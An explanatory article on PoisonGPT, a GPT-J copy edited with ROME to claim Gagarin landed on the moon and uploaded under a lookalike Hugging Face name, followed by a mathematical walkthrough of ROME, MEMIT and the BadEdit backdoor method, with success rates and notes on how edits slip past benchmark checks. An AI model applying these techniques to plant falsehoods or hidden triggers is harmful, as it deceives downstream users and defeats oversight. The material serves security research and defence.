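# PoisonGPT, BadEdit and the use of model editing to plant falsehoods and backdoors in language models

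## PoisonGPT: an altered copy of GPT-J on a public model hub

PoisonGPT is a copy of the language model GPT-J-6B, altered to state one falsehood. When asked who first set foot on the moon, it names the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong. The company Mithril Security published it in July 2023 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under an account name that left out one letter of the real publisher's name. Mithril meant it as a warning that people can tell little about a model they download.

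The falsehood is stored in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Mithril put it there by model editing, which changes a small part of a trained model's weights to alter a chosen answer or behaviour without retraining the whole model. Model editing has legitimate uses, such as correcting an outdated fact, but it can also plant an error while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour looking normal.

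In 2024, researchers at Nanyang Technological University introduced BadEdit, a method that uses model editing to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. PoisonGPT has no secret trigger and gives the false answer to anyone who asks the question directly, so testers and ordinary users are both more likely to come across it than a backdoor.

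### How Mithril made and published the model

GPT-J-6B comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab that releases its models for free on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a model hub, a site where people publish model weights for others to download. Each model has a repository, a folder of files whose name combines the publisher's account name and the model's name. The genuine GPT-J-6B repository is EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B.

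In *PoisonGPT*, the post on Mithril's blog that announced the exercise, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin describe how they downloaded GPT-J from EleutherAI's repository and picked a statement to change. They then applied Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a 2022 method that writes a single new association into one matrix of the model, and uploaded the result to a new account called EleuterAI, without the "h". Mithril Security also keeps a copy under its own name, *gpt-j-6B* (2023), which was uploaded on 2 July 2023 according to its upload history.

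Mithril stated on the fake page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), which the AI Incident Database also reproduces. It did not disclose that it had rigged the model to give false information. Many users never visit such a page, because a program can fetch a model from the hub by name alone, as Huynh and Hardouin do in their own example. Users of the hub did not insist on documentation at the time either. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), a survey of Hugging Face, found that the ninth most downloaded model there had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card, the page that describes a model.

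Hugging Face shut down the lookalike repository, *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B*, and its page now shows only a notice that it broke the site's terms of service and content guidelines. Huynh and Hardouin say the hub acted because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. There is no sign that any check by the hub had flagged it before then. Huynh told Vice that Mithril had exchanged several messages with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned that it planned to upload the model. In retrospect, he said, more coordination would have helped "to properly market our findings".

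More than two years after the upload, Mithril Security's edited model, *gpt-j-6B*, was still open to anyone on Hugging Face. The site's automatic file scan had marked the first of the model's three large weights files "Safe". The scan looks for code that could run on a user's computer when the file opens. It does not check the model's answers, so the label does not rule out falsehoods such as the one planted about the moon landing.

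Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice she agreed that the provenance of models, meaning evidence of who published a set of weights and how they were produced, is a key issue. She also granted that current ways of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour. But she called Mithril's framing an advertisement for the company, and said the exercise had really exposed the opacity of training data. That last point fits the case badly, because Mithril made its change after training and touched no training data. A complete public record of what EleutherAI had trained on would not have revealed it. Tousignant's proposed remedy also included a verifiable connection between the documented data and the model, which is the part relevant to PoisonGPT.

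### From the uploader to the pupil

Huynh and Hardouin illustrate the potential harm with an imagined school that wants a chatbot to teach history. Someone at the school reads that GPT-J is a good open model, but downloads the altered copy from the hub. The school builds its chatbot on this copy and gives it to pupils. A pupil asks who was the first person on the moon and is told it was Gagarin. A teacher who then asks a different question gets a correct answer and sees no reason for concern.

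The uploader knows exactly what is wrong with the model. The school, which built the chatbot, could in principle have noticed the missing letter or the warning on the page. The pupil sees neither, because the chatbot carries the school's name and doesn't show the repository. An end user can only judge the answers, and Gagarin is a good choice for fooling a twelve-year-old because he was the first human in space and a poor textbook might contain the same error.

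The school is fictional. Mithril put a demonstration chatbot online, but no school, firm or other builder is known to have used PoisonGPT in a product. Vice reported that users downloaded PoisonGPT over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh said he was "pretty sure" that these users knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and he thought it rather unlikely that anyone had used the model in production. He had no evident way of checking who they were, but his guess is reasonable because the model's page carried a warning and a blog post explained the trick. Nobody has come forward to say they were fooled.

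### What the ToxiGen score can show

Huynh and Hardouin argue that a hub could not protect itself by testing every model before accepting it. Their only measured evidence is a comparison of the original GPT-J and the edited copy on the ToxiGen benchmark, where the two differed in accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. They argue that if the original had scored high enough to be admitted, the edited copy would have too.

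That is true on ToxiGen, but it says little about performance on anything else. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a collection of over 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, balanced between toxic and benign sentences for each group. It tests whether a system can recognise hateful text, including text that avoids slurs. It does not test knowledge of the Apollo programme, so an edited model would probably score about the same whether it credited the moon landing to Gagarin or to Armstrong. The result is some evidence that the edit did not badly damage one unrelated ability, but Huynh and Hardouin give only the gap between the two scores, not the scores themselves. Because the set is balanced, a model that merely guessed would get about half the sentences right both before and after an edit, and so would also show almost no gap.

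Huynh and Hardouin do not report whether the model still gives Gagarin as the answer when the question is reworded, for example as who commanded the first lunar landing or what Armstrong is famous for. Nor do they report whether nearby facts stayed intact, such as the date of Gagarin's real flight or the names of the other Apollo astronauts. They state that the model is accurate on all prompts except the target one, and support this with one example of a correct answer. But they also say that in the well-known case where ROME moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the edited model will answer related questions consistently with the new location. These two claims are in tension, because an edit that carries over to related questions changes more than the target prompt. The extent of that spread would then need to be measured.

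The same post contains a better argument, which does not depend on ToxiGen. A quiz that included the moon landing would have caught PoisonGPT at once, but whoever plants a falsehood can choose one that no public quiz contains. Huynh and Hardouin point out that the community would have to keep inventing benchmarks to keep up, and that a filter has to let healthy models through while stopping bad ones. This seems right, but it rests on the number of possible questions, and the exercise did not test it. It also applies only to checks that put questions to a model. The ToxiGen score has no bearing on a different kind of check, comparing the model's weights with those of the original.

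### How much the lookalike name matters

Huynh and Hardouin list impersonation as an optional step and say it is not difficult to defend against, since it relies on users mistakenly leaving out the "h" in "EleutherAI". They add that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the real name. Mithril did not break into EleutherAI's account or replace any files there, so anyone who typed the name correctly got the unaltered model.

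*I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, identified no case on Hugging Face of typosquatting, the practice of registering a near-miss of a trusted name. It did suggest why typosquatting might be harder to defend against there than in ordinary software. A tiny variation on a popular software library's name is suspicious in itself, but model names routinely vary slightly because people publish different sizes and versions of the same model. A filter that looks for near-misses will therefore overlook attacks that exploit this convention. Hugging Face did let organisations verify their identity by showing that they controlled a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* put adoption at 3.19%, so a missing badge told a downloader almost nothing.

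Later cases suggest that Mithril underestimated the risk of impersonation. In August 2023 a security researcher who goes by threlfall_hax created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, employees of those organisations took the accounts for official ones and asked to join, even though they had not misspelled the names. This gave the researcher control over any models they uploaded. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, has since described a technique it calls model namespace reuse and concluded that a model's name alone is not enough to establish trust.

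HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository that appeared in May 2026, imitating a genuine OpenAI release and copying its description almost word for word. It reached first place on the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer considers the figures almost certainly inflated. The attackers used it to distribute a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines, not to spread false facts. The attack showed that Mithril's method of reaching victims was practical, although a scan for malicious code has at least some chance of finding this kind of payload.

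### Demonstrated and asserted

Huynh and Hardouin announce near the top of their post that Mithril is building AICert, a tool meant to supply cryptographic proof of a model's provenance, and they end by inviting readers to join the waiting list. Vice called the exercise a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt", and both descriptions seem fair. The edited model was real and others could inspect it, but Mithril's commercial motive is a reason for caution about the post's broader claims, such as its claim that there is currently no way to know where models come from.

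MITRE's catalogue entry for PoisonGPT distinguishes fairly clearly between what happened and what could have happened. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, classes the case as an "exercise" and reserves "incident" for attacks by real adversaries. It breaks the case into seven steps. In the four that took place, Mithril obtained GPT-J, edited it with ROME, compared it with the original on ToxiGen, and uploaded it under the similar name. The other three are possible consequences: unwitting users could have downloaded the model and built it into applications, users of those applications could lose trust in them, and they could also lose trust in the original model's creators or in AI generally. When MITRE (2023) announced that it had added the case, it likewise said only that people who downloaded the model "were at risk" of receiving and spreading misinformation.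 However, MITRE also cites the 0.1% difference on ToxiGen as evidence that the model's behaviour can be difficult to detect, a claim the benchmark cannot support.

Huynh and Hardouin go much further than MITRE. They imagine a hostile organisation or state with enough resources to get an altered model to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard. The model would then put backdoors in the code that programming assistants write, or spread misinformation on a scale "shaking entire democracies". The exercise did not test this scenario, as Mithril changed only one fact, in a model that Huynh described to Vice as "not very powerful". To cause political harm, an attacker would need to plant falsehoods that matter to voters and that the model repeats however people phrase the question. Many builders would have to adopt the model, and their users would have to believe it over everything else they read.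 The post contains no evidence on any of these points, and Huynh also told Vice that the consequences of PoisonGPT itself were "minor".

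## How one false fact is written into a model's weights

Mithril used ROME to plant the false claim that Gagarin landed on the moon, but Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the method to study where a language model stores its facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they tested their theory about the location by changing the weights there to see whether a fact would change too. Later work has cast doubt on part of the theory, but the edit itself works.

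### The feed-forward layer as a store

A language model such as GPT-J cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of blocks (28 in GPT-J). In each block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer processes every position separately. Both add their results to the hidden state. After the last block, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

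The feed-forward layer contains two matrices. The first, together with a simple non-linear function, turns the hidden state into a vector, the key k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give another vector, the value v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which the key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value encodes what the model has learned about it, such as that it is in Seattle.

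Training produced this table, and all its entries share the same weights. A matrix that stores many pairs can therefore return each value only approximately, and changing one entry can disturb others.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which layers supply a fact. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the researchers leave the prompt unaltered and record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one hidden state to its clean value and let the rest of the computation follow from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information necessary for the prediction.

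They did this with 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, around the 15th of the model's 48 layers, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Hidden states just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but the earlier effect at the subject's last token was a discovery. That location makes sense because the model reads from left to right and has the whole name only at that point.

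Two further experiments pointed to the feed-forward layers. At the subject's last token, restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the feed-forward layers in their corrupted state, restoring hidden states in the lowest layers no longer helped. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

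Results for GPT-J were similar, although attention in its first layers seemed to matter more. There were exceptions, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric, for which the decisive token was "Mitsubishi". Restoring one feed-forward output at a time did almost nothing, and the effect appeared only when the researchers restored about ten neighbouring layers together. Recall therefore seems to be spread over several layers, yet ROME edits only one.

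### The three steps of the edit

Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes a key, k*, for the subject. The key varies somewhat with the words before the name, so ROME runs the name through the model after different openings and averages the results.

It then searches for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if W returned it at the subject's last token. The search adjusts v* in small steps, each raising the probability of "Paris", without changing the weights. A penalty discourages any v* that changes how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the location the model gives for the tower but not its description as a tower.

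Only the last step alters the model. ROME replaces W with a new matrix, W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The column vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the editor wants for k* and the value W currently returns. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how much the edit changes W's output for any other key, and the denominator scales the update so that the output for k* changes by exactly v* − Wk*. ROME therefore adds a rank-one update to W, the product of one column vector and one row vector.

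The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. It appears in the formula because the update solves a least-squares problem. If W is already the best fit to the old keys K and their values V, then WC = VKᵀ. The new weights W′ must satisfy W′k* = v* while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible, so W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation gives (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. The requirement W′k* = v* then determines Λ.

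An example with two numbers per vector shows what the formula does. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and ordinary text has produced only two keys, (2, 0) and (0, 1). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit must change W so that it returns v* = (2, 5) for the key k* = (2, 1).

- The gap v* − Wk* is (2, 5) − (2, 1) = (0, 4).
- C⁻¹k* is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).
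- The denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so Λ = (0, 2).
- The update has rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), which gives W′ the rows (1, 0) and (1, 3).

The target key now returns (2, 5), as intended. The key (1, −0.5) still returns (1, −0.5), because its product with (0.5, 1) is zero. But the key (2, 0), which ordinary text uses, now returns (2, 2) instead of (2, 0). The edit changes the output for every key except those whose product with C⁻¹k* is zero. Real keys have thousands of numbers instead of two, so many more of them can have a product close to zero. Subjects that resemble the target, however, tend to have similar keys, so they are the most likely to be affected.

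C affects where the leak goes but does not prevent it. Without C, the common key (2, 0) would have moved further, to (2, 3.2), and the rarer key (0, 1) would have moved less, to (0, 1.8) instead of (0, 3). The total squared error over both keys is 8 with C and 10.9 without it. C therefore favours material that appears often in Wikipedia's text, and may protect rarer material less.

### What the edit does to GPT-J

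Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose, each with reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects. They chose falsehoods that the model found unlikely to begin with. Three scores matter most here:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one.
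- **Paraphrase** is the same share for reworded prompts.
- **Neighbourhood** is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer keeps the higher probability. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the Louvre should stay there.

Meng and colleagues tested 2,000 of these edits on GPT-J and obtained the following percentages. Fine-tuning here means further training of one layer on the false statement.

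| GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning either changed the model's answers about related subjects or failed to carry over to new wordings. ROME largely avoided both faults, though the neighbourhood score fell by about four points. The paraphrase score matters most to an attacker, because users will not phrase a question the way the attacker did. Given these results, PoisonGPT's false answer about Gagarin probably survives some rewording of the question.

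The scores are lenient in one respect, because the false answer only has to be more probable than the true one, even if the model would write something else. This matters little for the edited prompts, where the false answer led by an average of 99 percentage points. On paraphrases, the average lead was 74 points. The paraphrases also keep the subject's name the same, so they do not show what happens when a user calls the subject something else.

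Longer samples of text show damage that the automatic scores miss. After GPT-2 XL was edited to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, it also wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and the penalty in the second step had not prevented it. Fifteen volunteers who compared samples also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning.

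### One direction only, and a doubt about location

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. A model edited to name Gagarin as the first man on the moon may therefore still say that Neil Armstrong walked on it when asked what Armstrong did, and a careful questioner could catch the contradiction. The original ROME also edits only one fact at a time, a limit that later methods removed.

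The theory behind ROME has held up less well than the method itself. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a fact is stored barely helps in overwriting it. The study took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, ran causal tracing on each, and edited each with ROME at a range of layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits succeeded, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit, but ROME could still overwrite them by editing the usual layers.

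Part of this looks like a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They tentatively suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute.

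Causal tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the original fact. This doesn't hinder an attacker, who can overwrite a fact without locating it.

### Planting misinformation on purpose

Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues tested how well this works on five models with seven or eight billion weights each. They compared common-knowledge falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", with specialist ones, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". Their efficacy score is stricter than CounterFact's because the model has to produce the planted answer.

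On Llama3-8b, ROME reached 90% efficacy for common-knowledge falsehoods and 52% for specialist ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods are generally harder to plant, although ROME did slightly better with them on two of the other four models, Alpaca and Vicuna. The difference was more consistent when the question referred to the subject by another name, such as "immunizations" instead of "vaccines". ROME's success on Llama3-8b was then 72% for common-knowledge falsehoods and 29% for specialist ones, and the other four models all showed a gap in the same direction.

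Fine-tuning a single layer did about as well on Llama3-8b, with 88% for common-knowledge falsehoods and 67% for specialist ones. Results varied widely on other models. ROME reached 85% on one version of Mistral, compared with 29% for fine-tuning, but on Alpaca fine-tuning reached 78% and ROME 45%. The risk therefore does not depend on ROME, and restricting ROME alone would achieve little. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure the effect on neighbouring facts, where fine-tuning had done badly in GPT-J.

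Llama3-8b's scores on tests of general ability changed little after a misinformation edit with ROME. Averaged over five edits, its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 62.4% to 61.1%. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions, which asks for short factual answers, fell from 35.8% to 35.2%, and scores on two reasoning tests hardly moved. Edits that corrected a model's errors lowered BoolQ accuracy slightly more, to 59.9%, so a small drop does not distinguish a malicious edit from a benign one. BoolQ is also not a sensitive test here, because the unedited model scored not far above chance.

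The same experiments showed that an edit can change answers unrelated to its subject. Chen and colleagues planted single biased sentences in Llama3-8b, such as one saying that the poor performer in math is female, and then asked it unrelated questions about people. One sentence about gender raised the measured bias on gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. The measure counts any answer other than "unknown" or its equivalent as biased, so the edit may mainly have made the model more likely to pick somebody when the question gave no grounds for it, rather than spreading prejudice as such.

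Such an attack could clearly do harm in medicine. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues used ROME's rank-one formula to plant false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar, in GPT-J and three other models with fewer than ten billion weights. Over 1,025 test statements, the false completion became much more probable and the true one less probable, even when the question was reworded. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change.

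Han and colleagues stress that the attack alters only about 1.1% of the weights. That figure reflects the size of the edited matrix, in which a rank-one update usually changes nearly every number, if only slightly, so it gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour shifts. A more informative test used statements tied to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The edited Llama-3 8B gave a different answer from the unedited model 36% of the time, although this counts all changed answers, not just those that went from right to wrong. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Han and colleagues found that the rank-one edit consistently outperformed fine-tuning. The results may differ because fine-tuning's performance depends on how it is done.

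### Whether the model reasons with the planted fact

A model can repeat a planted falsehood without drawing any conclusions from it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not infer that visitors pay for the lift in euros. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that take two or more steps to answer. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B recalled the planted facts 100% of the time when asked about them directly. Its accuracy on questions that built on those facts rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%, even though a question counted as correct if the model got any one of several wordings right.

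Models seem to reason better with plausible changes. When the edits reflected real events, such as a change of officeholder, accuracy on the multi-step questions was 45.6%. Mao and colleagues give no figure from before those edits, so some of the difference may come from easier questions or from facts the model had already learned. They also report that stronger models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, reason more readily from planted facts, but those tests put the falsehoods in the prompt rather than the weights, so they provide no evidence about ROME.

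Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Believe It or Not*, which tested how far an implanted fact behaves like genuine knowledge, for instance whether it carries over to related contexts. Direct edits to the weights did poorly. Fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that all treated the false fact as true often succeeded, except where the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. An attacker who wants a falsehood to affect a model's reasoning would probably do better with this slower method, but ROME is enough to produce a wrong answer to a direct question, as in PoisonGPT.

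Mao and colleagues' results on side effects are harder to reconcile. Scores on broad benchmarks hardly moved, with BoolQ falling from 62.2% to 61.1%, and the researchers conclude that such edits are hard to notice. Yet on questions paired with the edits to check for unintended changes, only 41.7% of Llama3-8B's answers stayed as they should. Both findings can be true, since a broad benchmark mostly tests subjects far from the edit. But they suggest that edits seem clean in large part because of which questions people have tested.

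### Models with many feed-forward layers per block

Most of this evidence comes from dense models, in which every token passes through the same feed-forward layer in each block. Many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Each block has several smaller feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so there is no single W to edit. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this complicates editing. The output mixes several experts, so the others can dilute a change to one. An edit in one block can also make the routers in later blocks choose different experts for the same text.

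The older methods do not transfer well to mixture-of-experts models. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* that a direct adaptation of ROME's multi-fact successor fell well short of its results on dense models. Methods built for mixture-of-experts models do better. Gu and colleagues restrict each expert's update to directions that a set of protected prompts does not use, much as the edit in the toy case did not affect the key (1, −0.5). After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, they report 99.3% efficacy, 94.1% on paraphrases and 81.0% on neighbouring facts, compared with 84.5% on neighbouring facts before editing.

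On GPT-OSS-20B, efficacy was 95.9%, but only 44.1% of paraphrases followed the edit, so a user who worded the question differently would often have got the true answer. The new architecture therefore makes editing harder but does not prevent it. Both models are mid-sized, and it is not yet known whether planting a fact would work as well in the largest open models.

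## How BadEdit writes a backdoor into a model's weights

A ROME edit changes a model's answer about one subject, but a backdoor has to work on any subject whenever the trigger appears. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that model editing can do this with 15 examples and a few minutes of computing. The attack worked very well on the two older models the paper mainly studied, but much less well in other researchers' later tests on newer models.

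### Why one key is not enough

ROME can use one averaged key for a subject because that key varies only somewhat between sentences. But a trigger is usually a rare word that the attacker inserts into a text at random. Before the edited layer, attention mixes information from the preceding words into the trigger's hidden state, so the same trigger produces different keys in a film review and a news report.

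In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, the edit stored a new value for the key (2, 1) and changed W's output for any other key in proportion to that key's product with (0.5, 1). Suppose the trigger's key is (2, 1) in one sentence and (2, −1) in another. The product of (2, −1) with (0.5, 1) is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, so W returns the same value as before the edit, and the trigger has no effect in the second sentence.

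Li and colleagues therefore derive a separate key-value pair from each of 15 examples. To make each example, they take an ordinary input with its correct answer, such as a film review labelled "Positive", insert the trigger and replace the answer with the attacker's. The key is the vector that enters W at the trigger's position, and a search like ROME's finds a value that makes the attacker's answer as probable as possible. The keys form the columns of a matrix K_b, and the values those of V_b.

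### The update for many pairs

BadEdit's formula for writing many pairs at once comes from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They found that ROME breaks down when applied repeatedly. After 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J, only 21.0% of the new facts held, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT wrote the same facts with 96.7% success and left accuracy on unrelated questions at 26.6%.

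ROME insists that W return exactly the new value for the new key. MEMIT drops that requirement and looks for the change Δ that gives the smallest total squared error over the old pairs and the new ones together. The best compromise satisfies

(W + Δ)(C + K_bK_bᵀ) = VKᵀ + V_bK_bᵀ

where K, V and C have the same meaning as in ROME's derivation. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ, which holds here too, leaves Δ(C + K_bK_bᵀ) = (V_b − WK_b)K_bᵀ. If R_b stands for V_b − WK_b, the difference between the values the attacker wants and those W now returns, then

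Δ = R_bK_bᵀ(C + K_bK_bᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-number example, ROME moved W's output for (2, 1) from (2, 1) to (2, 5). MEMIT's formula, given the same single pair, moves it only to (2, 3.67), two thirds of the way. In return, it changes the output for the ordinary key (2, 0) less, to (2, 1.33) instead of ROME's (2, 2).

Now suppose the attacker wants the same change for both of the trigger's keys, (2, 1) and (2, −1). With both in K_b, each gets two thirds of the change, so the trigger has an effect in both sentences. But the ordinary key (2, 0) shifts just as far, because it is the part the two trigger keys share. In a real model, each key has thousands of numbers, so a trigger's keys can share a direction that ordinary text hardly uses. This is probably one reason rare words make better triggers than common ones. When Li and colleagues tried two everyday words as triggers on GPT2-XL, the attack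 succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the rare words they tried.

### Protecting normal behaviour

An edit built only from film reviews relabelled "Negative" could teach the model that film reviews in general are negative. Li and colleagues counter this by adding a second term, computed from clean counterparts of the examples, which have no trigger and keep their correct answers. The full BadEdit update is

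Δ = R_bK_bᵀ(C + K_bK_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_cK_cᵀ(C + K_cK_cᵀ)⁻¹

The terms are as follows:

- **K_b** holds the keys at the trigger's position in the altered examples.
- **R_b** holds the differences between the values that produce the attacker's answer and W's current output for those keys.
- **K_c** and **R_c** are the same quantities for the clean examples, with values that favour the correct answer.
- **C** represents the keys of ordinary text. The larger it is relative to the other terms, the more the update protects what the model already does.

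(The BadEdit paper swaps ROME's names for the two matrices of the feed-forward layer. W here is still the second one.)

Adding two separately computed updates is simpler than solving for both sets of pairs exactly, which would put K_bK_bᵀ and K_cK_cᵀ inside a single inverse. The sum is close to the exact solution only if the trigger's keys and the clean keys overlap very little, so it does not guarantee that the clean update cancels the backdoor update's side effects.

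BadEdit changes W in three consecutive layers. Following MEMIT, it spreads the change about evenly across them. The first layer supplies a third of the required change, the second supplies half of what remains, and the last supplies the rest. BadEdit also processes the examples in small batches and edits the model after each one, because pairs from many different sentences interfere with one another when a single edit has to fit them all. On one task with GPT2-XL, some triggers that never worked with two batches worked nearly every time with five.

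### What the backdoors did

Li and colleagues mainly tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in AGNews it assigns a news item to one of four topics. The third task used prompts about people's mother tongues from CounterFact, the collection of false statements used to test ROME. In ConvSent, the model gives its opinion on a topic. Someone who knew the trigger word could, for example, add it to a favourable review to make the model classify the review as negative.

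The table gives attack success rates on GPT-J, in percent. "Clean training" means further training on data without the trigger. That data was the task's full training set for SST-2 and AGNews, and a general set of instructions and answers for the other two.

| Task | Attacker's output | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "Negative" | 100.00 | 89.34 |
| AGNews | "Sports" | 100.00 | 85.13 |
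| CounterFact | "Hungarian" | 99.97 | 99.85 |
| ConvSent | A negative opinion | 96.92 | 84.39 |

The edit barely changed GPT-J's performance on inputs without the trigger. Accuracy on SST-2 went from 64.2% to 64.3%, or from 92.7% to 92.6% when the prompt included a few solved examples. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages unrelated to film reviews, the share of exactly correct answers went from 55.6% to 55.5%. A user who checked the model on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

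BadEdit took 380 seconds to plant the sentiment backdoor in GPT-J. Fine-tuning the whole model on all 67,349 SST-2 training examples, half of them poisoned, took 16,190 seconds and succeeded almost as often, at 99.5%, but the fine-tuned model's CoQA score was only 40.2%. This comparison is fairer than the paper's main one, where the rival methods also had just 15 examples and, Li and colleagues suspect, overfitted to them. Full fine-tuning took only about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, which would not deter a serious attacker, so BadEdit's more important advantage is that it left the rest of the model intact.

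The figure of 15 examples leaves out the 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text used to compute C, which Li and colleagues took ready-made from the MEMIT project. The 380 seconds presumably leave out the time to compute C as well. These omissions matter less in practice than they may seem to, because the text is public and unrelated to the target task. Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-ROT*, later found that a hundredth of the usual sample or less gave essentially the same results. Attackers could also come to need less expertise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests whether a general-purpose language model can write the weight changes itself.

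### How robust the backdoor is

Li and colleagues call the backdoor robust, mainly because it survives clean fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on both classification tasks with GPT2-XL. With GPT-J, the trigger no longer worked on at least one input in ten. That is still a serious backdoor, and a user who had fine-tuned the model on clean data might wrongly believe it was gone.

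The attack depends more on the exact answer words. When the prompt for SST-2 used "Bad" instead of "Negative" as the unfavourable label, success on GPT-J fell from 100% to 58%. On AGNews, replacing "Sports" with "Athlete" cut it to 73%. This makes sense, because BadEdit chooses each value to raise the probability of a particular word. The model seems to have learned largely to write "Negative" after the trigger, and only partly to classify the review as unfavourable. The 58% may overstate how well the backdoor carried over, since there is no figure for how often the unedited model would have answered "Bad".

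Rewording the rest of the prompt reduced the attack's success less. Li and colleagues put the average drop at under five percentage points, although GPT-J's success rate fell 18 points on AGNews. They also write that success under all these changes was "nearly always" above 90%, but it was above 90% in only 14 of the 20 cases they report. They state a success rate of over 95% across four tasks and five models, but Llama-2-7B reached only 91.6% on CounterFact. These claims slightly overstate a strong result.

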